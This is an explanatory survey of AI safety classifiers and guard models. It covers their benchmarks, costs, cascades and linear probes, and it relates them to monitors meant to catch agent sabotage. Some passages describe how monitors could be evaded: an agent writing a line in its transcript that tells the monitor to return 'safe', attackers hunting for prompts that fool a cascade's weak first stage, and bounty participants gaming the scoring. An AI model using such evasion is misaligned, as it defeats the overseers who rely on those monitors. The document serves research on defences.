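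Astroware also generated training data from written rules, but for a much wider range of harms. Its constitution consists of 29 documents on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Astroware used these to produce about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages, 35% of them harmful. Training took fairly little compute. The smaller model took eight hours on two high-end GPUs, and the larger one took 31 hours.

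The main addition is a systematic version of Anthropic's paired rules, in which every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same subject and much of the same vocabulary. For example, "accelerant" and "pour pattern" appear both in requests about arson and in harmless questions about fire investigation. Astroware also had the generator imitate the length and tone of real prompts, because machine-written requests tend to be too tidy and explicit.

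HaloGuard classifies only the user's prompt. It has no output, streaming or exchange classifier, so it lacks the parts of Anthropic's system that check an answer as it is generated. Astroware also states that the models do not inspect an agent's tool calls or execution record.

All the published results are Astroware's own. Across seven English test sets for prompts, the smaller model averages an F1 of 90.9% and the larger one 92.1%. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the best of the other guard models tested, averages 87.0%. The largest gains are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and HaloGuard's training data drew on the training portions of both datasets.

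This familiarity does not explain the whole lead. On the three test sets with no counterpart in Astroware's list of training sources, the smaller HaloGuard averages 94.1%, compared with 90.9% for PolyGuard-Qwen. Nearly all of that difference comes from OpenAI's moderation set.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also reports a corrected F1 of 95.3% for the smaller model, but this figure deserves less weight. Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its models disagreed with the test labels and judged about half of the labels wrong under its own constitution. It corrected only cases that had counted against the models, so the score could only rise. The larger model's false positive rate is also uncertain, because it appears as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

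In an early version, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts in its generated data, so the classifier learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware then translated harmless prompts too, but this only partly fixed the problem. In its multilingual evaluation, the smaller model still flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones.

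Astroware blames a shortage of harmful examples in those languages. But its own figures show an even smaller share of harmful examples for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the false positive rate is 22.5%, so the cause is still unclear.

### What the method needs

The method requires a harm that can be described in writing. Chemical weapons suit it well because a treaty already lists the most dangerous substances, and the steps from acquiring them to using them are known. Instructions for purifying a nerve agent are also dangerous whatever the user's purpose. But an AI agent's action may be routine in one task and sabotage in another, so a monitor's constitution would have to describe how the action relates to the task.

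The method also needs a model that can write convincing examples of the harm. Anthropic could use its own helpful-only models. Developers without such a model may lose harmful examples to refusals. When Astroware translated harmful prompts, it typically lost 5% to 20% of them in each language this way. One model refused in Swahili, and the refusal ended up in the training data because the filter looked for English phrases.

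The automatic checks also depend on capable models. In a trial with Amharic, the model that checked whether translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30, although Astroware's other checks and a manual review found them accurate. Astroware turned this check off for Amharic and several other African languages.

Generating training data for control monitors would be harder, because it would require long transcripts with believable tool results and sabotage as subtle as a capable agent might attempt. A monitor trained on clumsy examples could miss careful sabotage, and developers have few real cases to test it on.

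## gpt-oss-safeguard: what special training adds to general ability

gpt-oss-safeguard reads and reasons about the developer's policy each time it runs, so it needs only a description of a harm, which a developer may be able to write even if they can't generate convincing examples. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning gpt-oss, its general open-weight model, so anyone can compare the same model with and without the special training.

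### A policy in place of a learned taxonomy

Llama Guard learned Meta's categories in training, but gpt-oss-safeguard has no standard list. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find fake reviews.

Models trained on a fixed taxonomy can fail badly at such tasks. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules, including a ban on emojis. The 4-billion-parameter version caught fewer than 2% of the violations.

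The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis wrote a typical policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and published it in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The policy instructs the model to classify the user's message and never to follow instructions inside it. It then defines requests for harmful help, harmful depictions and benign mentions of sensitive topics, such as those in news or fiction. Next, it lists nine prohibited subjects and gives six labelled examples, which include a question about how to build a pipe bomb, labelled a violation, and a permitted question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history. The policy ends with the output format.

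The developer changes the rules by editing this text. OpenAI says it can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI recommends the method for new or changing harms, for subjects too nuanced for a small classifier, and for developers with too few samples to train one. Sabotage by agents fits this description.

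The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one has 21 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger uses 5.1 billion and the smaller 3.6 billion, according to OpenAI's model card. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

The method comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool trained by reinforcement learning to label content against policies, with a reward for matching human experts' judgements. Developers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to find out why it chose a label, which helps them spot unclear wording in a policy. But OpenAI did not directly train the reasoning, and warns that the model sometimes invents content there, including rules that are not in the policy.

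### The same model with and without the training

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) has the clearest figures on what the training added. The table gives them in per cent. The first results column comes from an internal test with several policies at once, and the other two are F1 scores on public datasets.

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
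|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

On the internal test, the special training added 11.5 points to the smaller model's score and 13.8 to the larger one's. Without that training, the two models scored within half a point of each other, so size alone made almost no difference. With it, even the smaller model matched gpt-5-thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest general models.

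The internal test is strict because a text counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. Suppose a model is right about each policy with probability a, and its errors are independent. With k policies, it gets them all right with probability

a × a × … × a = a^k.

OpenAI does not say how many policies it used. If errors on different policies were independent, the smaller model's rise from 32.1% to 43.6% would correspond to a rise on each policy from about 80% to 85% with five policies, or from 89% to 92% with ten. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the 11.5-point gain on the strict measure could come from a gain of three to five points per policy.

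The gains on the public sets were about that size, between 2.5 and 4.2 points, so the two kinds of test may be measuring much the same improvement. A small gain per judgement matters more when the operator needs many judgements to be right at once.

These results make a reasonable case for special training. It improved both model sizes on all three tests, and it let a small model apply several policies at once about as well as a much larger general model.

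The advantage over the general model nearly disappeared on ordinary moderation, though. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard was 3.1 points ahead of gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's old moderation set and 1.1 points behind it on ToxicChat. The internal test also used OpenAI's own policies and labels, so some of the gain there may come from familiarity with how OpenAI writes and interprets policies. That familiarity would be less useful to a developer with different rules.

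OpenAI also concedes, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard, which was trained on labelled examples, scored in the better of its two settings about three points above either version of gpt-oss-safeguard. Reading the policy at run time mainly helps when the rules change or no labelled examples exist.

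### Weaker resistance to planted instructions

The training seems to have made the models easier to mislead in some ways. OpenAI gave them a system message and a user message designed to override it. In the hijacking test, for example, the system message forbids the model from writing "access granted" unless the user meets a secret condition, and the user message is designed to elicit the phrase anyway. The table shows the share of attempts that each model resisted. In the tests marked "developer", the protected instruction was in a developer message, which ranks between the system and user messages.

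| Test | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 0.639 | 0.512 | 0.780 | 0.728 |
| Phrase protection (system) | 0.793 | 0.642 | 0.912 | 0.807 |
| Phrase protection (developer) | 0.661 | 0.439 | 0.909 | 0.789 |
| Password protection (system) | 0.947 | 0.930 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Password protection (developer) | 0.946 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
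| Extraction of the system message | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.993 |

The smaller model got worse on every test. The larger one got worse at withholding a phrase but much better at keeping its system message secret. The losses are surprising because OpenAI had trained both models to follow the higher-ranking message when messages conflict. OpenAI says that more research is needed to explain the losses.

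OpenAI ran these tests with the models acting as chatbots, a use it advises against, so they do not measure how often a planted instruction would change a label. But classification uses a similar layout, with the policy in the system message and the text under review in the user message. An agent could write a line in its own transcript instructing the monitor to return "safe", and a monitor that is worse at ignoring such lines would be a poor choice for control.

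### Outside tests

OpenAI does not seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. In March 2026 it published ready-made policies for the existing model and described them in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. Other researchers tested gpt-oss-safeguard against newer general models.

The most direct check is in *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank Capital One about a different guard model from Feng's AdaGuard. They ran the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and gpt-oss-20b, which lacks the special training, on five public safety sets. The average F1 was 91.2% with the training and 87.7% without it, a 3.5-point gain that is close to OpenAI's own figures. About three-fifths of the gain came from one set, WildGuardTest.

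They also tested both models on custom policies that Capital One had generated from public safety data. The special training raised the score by only 0.8 points, from 85.9% to 86.7%, which is weak support for the idea that it taught a general skill of applying unfamiliar policies. The comparison is imperfect because gpt-oss-safeguard ran at low reasoning effort, while gpt-oss ran at its default setting.

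In these tests, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote about eight times as much at high reasoning effort as at low effort, but its F1 fell to 82.8% on the public sets and 77.7% on the custom policies. The cause is unclear.

Gemma 4 26B, a general Google model without guard training, scored 90.6% on the public sets and 88.8% on the custom policies. It roughly matched gpt-oss-safeguard on familiar harms and beat it by two points on new rules. Within a year of gpt-oss-safeguard's release, a newer general model of similar size could do the same job from a prompt.

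### Long policies and missing knowledge

The gap between gpt-oss-safeguard and a frontier model is largest when policies are long and their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The easiest policy has about 16 independent rules. The next has about 29, including exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply. The hardest has about 33 and uses invented concepts, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

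The model must list every rule that the conversation violates, and there are usually about six. The main score is an average across four levels of error tolerance. For a conversation that violates six rules, two of the levels require a perfect list, and the other two allow one missed rule and one false addition. The table gives this score in per cent, first with the whole policy in the prompt and then with one rule at a time, along with the relevant parts of the policy.

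| Model and prompt | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| safeguard-20b, whole policy | 55.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| safeguard-120b, one rule | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |
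| safeguard-20b, one rule | 58.3 | 53.4 | 21.9 | 44.5 |

With the whole policy in the prompt, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did tolerably on independent rules, but their performance collapsed when the rules interacted. With one rule at a time, the larger version came within about three points of GPT-5.5 on average. It could apply most individual rules but had trouble working out how dozens of them fit together. An operator can do that work in advance by splitting up the policy, but must then run the model once per rule.

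This result contrasts with OpenAI's internal test, in which gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking, a general model, on several policies at once. The two results are compatible, because GPT-5.5 is newer than gpt-5-thinking and the rules in *SafePyramid* interact. The comparison is limited evidence about the effect of the safeguard training. Zhang and colleagues did not test gpt-oss without that training, and it might have done even worse. They also used frontier models, including GPT-5.4, to write and check the policies, which may have favoured GPT-5.5.

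Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved its scores on these harder policies, by 5.5 points on those with exceptions and 14.5 points on those with invented concepts, but added little on policies with independent rules.

A guard model may also lack the knowledge to recognise a harm. *SafePro* (2026) tested whether models could identify unsafe instructions given to agents doing professional work. Large general models, prompted as judges, were much more accurate than the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, even though that model had a policy written for the task. The paper attributes the gap to gpt-oss-safeguard's lack of knowledge of the professional fields. But gpt-oss-safeguard was still much more accurate than Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed taxonomy.

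### Training and the underlying model

Guard models built since gpt-oss-safeguard outperform general models in some tests, mostly their own developers' tests. *SingGuard* (2026) introduced a guard that averaged 74.2% accuracy when the policy varied, compared with 70.9% for a prompted Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. SingGuard led by 4.7 points when the new policy left the usual label unchanged, but by only 1.9 points when it reversed the label. The reversed cases are the ones that test whether a model follows the policy it has been given.

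Feng and colleagues compared their own 4-billion-parameter guard with DynaGuard, a guard of the same size from the developers of DynaBench, and found that the ranking depended on the test. On Feng's test, their model was 89.3% accurate and DynaGuard was 67.3% accurate. On DynaBench, DynaGuard scored higher, at 74.2% to 71.8%. Both models accept custom policies, but each did better on the kind of policy and text its developers had designed it for.

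Kazemi Rad and colleagues provide a better test of how special training compares with general ability, because they trained two general models of about 4 billion parameters in the same way. They used supervised fine-tuning on labelled examples with written reasoning, then reinforcement learning. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for individual policies on their custom-policy test.

| Starting model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
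|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 4B | 26.8 | 46.3 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |

Training added almost 38 points to Nemotron, an older model, and only about five to Gemma. Even after training, Nemotron scored ten points lower than Gemma had before it. Part of Nemotron's gain may have come from learning the output format, as with Llama 2, so its judgement probably improved less than its score did.

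The reinforcement learning also taught the models when reasoning was worthwhile. Whenever a model chose to reason about a policy, the team had it judge the same policy again without reasoning. The basic reward was 1.5 if reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict, −1.25 if it had overturned a correct one, and up to 1 if the verdict was correct either way. Towards the end of training, Gemma's reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where it was used and overturned a correct one in about 17%.

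Nearly all the benefit of reasoning was on hard policies, which the team identified by how often three other models disagreed about the verdict. On these policies, reasoning raised Gemma's F1 by seven to nine points, both before and after fine-tuning.

The comparison between Nemotron and Gemma is the most relevant of these results for control. A developer who trusts only an older model could improve it a lot by training it to apply written policies. If the developer also trusted a newer model of the same size, switching to it would help more than training the older one, and training the newer model would add a few more points.

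## Latency, computing cost and false alarms

A safety classifier can delay the chatbot's answer, uses computing power, and blocks some harmless requests. An operator can often reduce one of these problems without reducing the others. Running the classifier at the same time as the chatbot avoids most of the delay but uses just as much computing power. With a higher threshold, the classifier blocks fewer harmless requests, but it takes just as long to run and misses more harmful content.

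### Delay to the user

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of guard models on one test bench. The table gives the average time per text, the number of tokens each model generated, and the F1 score (%) on user requests and chatbot responses.

| Model | Time per text | Tokens written | F1, requests | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 29 ms | 3 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
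| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62 ms | 3 | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (strict) | 33 ms | 12 | 74.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 64 ms | 12 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 792 ms | 285 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| REALGUARD 8B | 57 ms | 15 | 82.8 | 81.6 |

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it takes 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3. It is also more accurate, by 12 points on requests and 16 on responses, but the written reasoning seems to explain little of that gap. Liu and colleagues took a model that had already learned to reason in writing and trained it further in two ways, once with written reasoning and once with labels alone. At 8 billion parameters, the average F1 was 83.6% with reasoning and 83.0% without it. At 3 billion, the label-only version was slightly ahead. The earlier training in reasoning may have helped the label-only version.

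REALGUARD, the team's own model, reasons without writing out its steps. It feeds its internal state back in as the next input before giving its labels. The 8-billion-parameter version does this between one and two times on average. If an operator wants an explanation for an audit, a separate small model writes one in about 245 ms.

The times in the table probably understate how long a single user would wait, because Liu and colleagues processed texts in batches of eight and reported the time per text. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard both in batches and on single texts. In batches of eight, the model handled 14 texts a second, or one every 71 ms, which is close to the 64 ms in the table. A single short text took 426 ms. If GuardReasoner is also this much slower on single texts, a user who sends one request would wait several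 seconds for its verdict.

GLiGuard has only 0.3 billion parameters. It is an encoder, a type of model that reads the whole text at once, and it scores every label in a single pass without generating tokens. On one data-centre GPU, it took 26 ms for a text of 64 tokens and 73 ms for one of 1,024 tokens, compared with 426 ms and 486 ms for Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model. GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7% on prompts and 82.7% on responses, compared with 88.7% and 84.1% for Qwen3Guard.

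Model size affected speed less than the amount of text the model generated. The largest ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took 85 ms on the short text because it generates only "Yes" or "No". The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was no faster than the 8-billion-parameter one, which suggests that fixed overheads took up much of the time in this test.

Some classifiers don't need a GPU. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. They labelled about 97,000 public prompts with Llama Guard 3 8B in under eight hours and trained several small models on the labels. They then tested these models on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. Many of the harmless prompts resembled violations.

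The team judged that DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter encoder, offered the best balance of quality and speed. It took 24 ms per prompt on a six-core desktop processor and 28 ms when limited to two virtual cores. It caught 77.1% of the harmful prompts but flagged 10.3% of the harmless ones. A 0.5-billion-parameter language model caught 70.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged only 3.8% of the harmless ones. The team ran the speed test on a compressed version of this model, which took 128 ms and was somewhat less accurate at naming the category of harm.

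Llama Guard 3, which produced the labels, caught 73.6% and flagged 4.8%. All three models used a threshold of 0.5, which may be a stricter cutoff for some models than for others, so part of the difference between them may come from that. Still, models at least sixteen times smaller than Llama Guard 3 came close to its performance on this test.

A classifier may delay users by less than its full running time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a small classifier can read a prompt while the chatbot is processing it, so the first word of the answer need not arrive any later. A separate classifier that checks the answer adds a delay of at least one step, because it can only score a token after the chatbot has produced it.

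### What the first constitutional classifiers cost

Refusals were the biggest problem with Anthropic's first prototype. Sharma and colleagues had set it up to put resisting attacks ahead of almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, which was far too much for a commercial product.

The improved classifiers for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the estimate is fairly imprecise. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% when applied to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

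Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Another allowed a rise of at most 5 points on harmless prompts designed to look harmful.

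The classifiers increased the cost of running the chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by an estimated 23.7%, based on the cost per token and a random sample of Claude.ai traffic. Prompting Sonnet itself to act as the classifier would have cost more than using the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers.

### Cascades

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so running a strong classifier on all of it is wasteful. In a cascade, a cheap classifier sees everything and passes suspicious cases to a dearer one. If the first stage costs C₁ per text, the second costs C₂, and the first stage escalates a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

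C = C₁ + f × C₂.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues take f from harmless traffic alone, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the bill.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two cascades. The first used a classifier about a third as dear as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. With C₂ set to 1, the cost is

C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of this, or 77%. Escalating even less would therefore save little, and the operator needs a cheaper first stage. In the second cascade, Anthropic used a linear probe, which costs almost nothing, and escalated about 5.5% of traffic:

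C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

This uses about an eighth of the compute of the first cascade. The table lists the compute reported for each system and the share of production traffic that each refused. Compute is scaled so that Anthropic's last-generation pair of input and output classifiers equals 100.

| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
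| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The ratio of 27.8 to 3.5 is 7.9, as the formula predicts. The formula also gives the compute needed to run the newer second-stage classifier on all traffic, which is about 64 on the table's scale whether calculated as 27.8 divided by 0.43 or 3.5 divided by 0.055. The older exchange classifier needed 150, about 2.3 times as much. The paper reports a threefold reduction, which does not quite fit the other figures, possibly because several of them are rounded.

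The reduction from 150 to 3.5 is about 43-fold. The newer classifier and its more efficient software account for a factor of roughly 2.3, the cascade for another 2.3, and replacing the first stage with a probe for nearly eight.

If the last-generation system added 23.7% to the chatbot's compute, as the 2025 classifiers did, the newest system would add about 0.8%, which is 3.5% of that increase. This estimate is rough because both the classifiers and the models they guarded had changed.

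The new system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of the last-generation system in the table, which is the like-for-like comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also contrasts the 0.05% with the 0.38% from Sharma and colleagues' paper, a nearly eightfold difference, but that earlier figure comes from a different system tested on different traffic. The new system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade, so some of the reduction in computing may have come with extra refusals.

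A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false positive rate should be a little lower. Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done without letting it act.

The first-stage probe can be oversensitive because it only escalates cases to the second stage. It escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused fewer than one in a hundred of those cases. If the probe had refused them all, refusals would have been about 110 times as common. The second stage adds delay only to the escalated cases.

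One weakness of a cascade is that the strong classifier never receives an attack that the first stage rates as harmless. An attacker can exploit this by searching for prompts that fool the weaker first stage. On a fixed test set, the weakness may not matter much. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed more of the strongest classifier's false alarms than its correct detections.

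### Linear probes

A chatbot computes thousands of numbers, its activations, at every layer for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

In Anthropic's probe, the activations a₁, a₂ and so on come from all the layers. A sigmoid turns z into a score between 0 and 1, as in the output classifier from 2025. The chatbot has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this comes to

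2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token (about two per parameter), roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The probe can also score each token as the chatbot produces it, without the one-step delay of a separate classifier.

Anthropic trained the probe with the 16-token average and the softmax-weighted loss, which allows low scores for harmless openings, as described in the section on constitutional classifiers. Each technique alone reduced the number of attacks that got past the probe, and using both worked best. The probe performed worse when it used activations from fewer layers.

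Once trained, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues apply this kind of average to each token's score s:

average after token n = α · sₙ + (1 − α) · (average after token n − 1).

The system uses an exponential moving average with α set to 0.5, so each new token's score makes up half of the average. It has to store only one number between tokens, whereas a 16-token average requires the last 16 scores.

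On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed fewer attacks than the small first classifier in Anthropic's two-stage cascade. It almost matched the second classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried retraining a copy of the chatbot's last layer as a classifier. On their test set, the retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that would add 25% to the chatbot's computing. The retrained layer would add about 4%, although the team gives this figure as an illustration because the true amount depends on confidential details of the model.

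### Averaging a probe with a classifier

In Anthropic's newest system, the second stage does not overrule the probe. The system combines their two scores, before the sigmoid, as

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −1. The combined score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.2, so at a threshold of 0 the system would refuse an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed.

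Averaging helps when two classifiers make different mistakes. If their errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, it reduces it by 25%.

This fits Anthropic's results. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, whereas combining the two separate classifiers helped only modestly. The team chose the weights on the test data, which would make the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

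The probe and the classifier were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The classifier must interpret the text from scratch, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal processing of that text, which may include the meaning of a disguised question if the model has decoded it to answer.

### Fast filters and slow reasoning at OpenAI

For a similar reason, OpenAI runs small classifiers before its slower Safety Reasoner in fields such as biology and self-harm. These classifiers screen for a subject, while Anthropic's probe screens for signs of harm, so a harmless biology question is more likely to reach the second stage in OpenAI's system than in Anthropic's.

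OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some cases, so the user receives the answer without waiting for the verdict. OpenAI can still step in if Safety Reasoner finds the answer unsafe. For images and video, Safety Reasoner instead checks the output in stages during generation, so that it can block unsafe material in time.

In October 2025 OpenAI said that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. At that maximum, safety reasoning adds about 19% to the rest of the computing, not far below the 23.7% that Anthropic's first classifiers added. OpenAI says it often uses relatively large amounts of computing for safety reasoning at the start of a launch.

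### When the classifier reads long transcripts

A control monitor can often work asynchronously too, reading the transcript while the agent works or after it finishes. No user is waiting for the verdict, so the monitor can spend several seconds reasoning. Delay matters because the agent can do more before someone stops it. The developer can make the agent wait for the verdict before any action that would be hard to undo. A pause of a few seconds adds little to a task that takes an hour.

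Computing becomes more important because transcripts are long. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that reads the transcript once, at the end, processes 100,000 tokens. If it rereads everything after each step, it processes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens.

A monitor can avoid repeating most of its earlier computation by storing it, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Written reasoning adds relatively little computation when the transcript is long. GuardReasoner's 285 tokens of reasoning are a large addition to a short chat message but a small one to a transcript of 100,000 tokens, if the monitor reasons only once.

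Cascades also save less if the monitor checks every step. Suppose the first stage escalates 5.5% of harmless steps, as Anthropic's probe does with chat traffic, and the steps are independent. The chance that it escalates at least one step in a harmless transcript of 100 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.055)^100 ≈ 99.7%.

If each escalation sends the whole transcript to the second stage, that stage processes almost all the text. False alarms tend to cluster in particular tasks, so the actual share would be lower. But a developer would still need a stricter threshold for each step, or a second stage that can judge a step from a short extract.

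By the same calculation, a final flag rate of 0.05% per step becomes about 4.9% per transcript. A false alarm from an asynchronous monitor takes up a reviewer's time without blocking anyone's request, so a developer might tolerate a higher rate than a chatbot company could. The limit then depends on how many flags the reviewers can handle.

Long inputs also affect the design of a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested one that averaged activations over the whole prompt, and it did worse than even their smallest separate classifier. In a long prompt, a short harmful passage barely changes the average. Their moving-average probe uses the highest value the average reaches, so a short passage can still trigger it. With the smoothing parameter α at 0.5, four consecutive high-scoring tokens bring the average to about 94% of their score. However, a longer transcript gives the probe more chances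 to raise a false alarm.

A probe takes little compute, which makes it attractive for monitoring agents, but it needs the activations of the model it monitors. A developer has to train a new probe for each model and either run it while the agent works or save the activations. If only the text of the transcript remains, the developer has to run the agent's model over it again to recover them. A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot see the activations.

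A probe's dependence on the model it monitors also makes it harder to trust. The probe reads that model's activations, whereas a separate trusted model reads the transcript with its own weights. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. They had in mind people who write jailbreaks, but in sabotage the model that produces the activations would itself be the adversary.

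## Robustness to attackers and to harmless lookalikes

A classifier that does well on a fixed test set can still fail against attackers who keep changing their approach until something works. Anthropic paid outsiders to break its constitutional classifiers to find out how long they would last. Classifiers also have to let through harmless text that resembles harmful text, and in a 2026 test, open guard models differed widely in how well they did this.

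### The first bounty programme

For their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues ran a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. About 800 people applied and they invited 405, including university professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. The team counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

The participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the reported jailbreak got the model to answer. A universal jailbreak would get it to answer all ten.

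An answer counted as a success only if it was detailed enough. The scoring worked as follows:

1. A helpful-only model, which does not refuse harmful requests, answered each question several times.
2. A language model turned the facts that these answers had in common into a rubric, a list of points to look for.
3. Another model counted how many of these points the participant's answer contained.
4. The answer succeeded if it scored at least half of the helpful-only model's average.

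For example, if the unguarded answers averaged eight points, a participant's answer needed four to pass. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. A real attacker would get less help, since someone without training cannot easily tell whether a chemical procedure is correct.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

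None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When answers needed the full detail, no report had more than five, and no participant had more than six across all of their reports. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since at the half-detail standard only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

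The team used the best participant's six out of ten to illustrate what the classifiers might do to someone attempting a long technical process. Suppose each step requires a detailed answer, the attacker gets one 60% of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps is then

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%.

Assuming independence probably makes the classifiers look better than they are, because a jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on similar steps.

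The scoring was easier to exploit than the classifiers. Some of the best reports relied on very long answers that earned rubric points through volume, and Sharma and colleagues considered many of these answers much less useful than their scores suggested. A software fault caused one apparent universal jailbreak by letting up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

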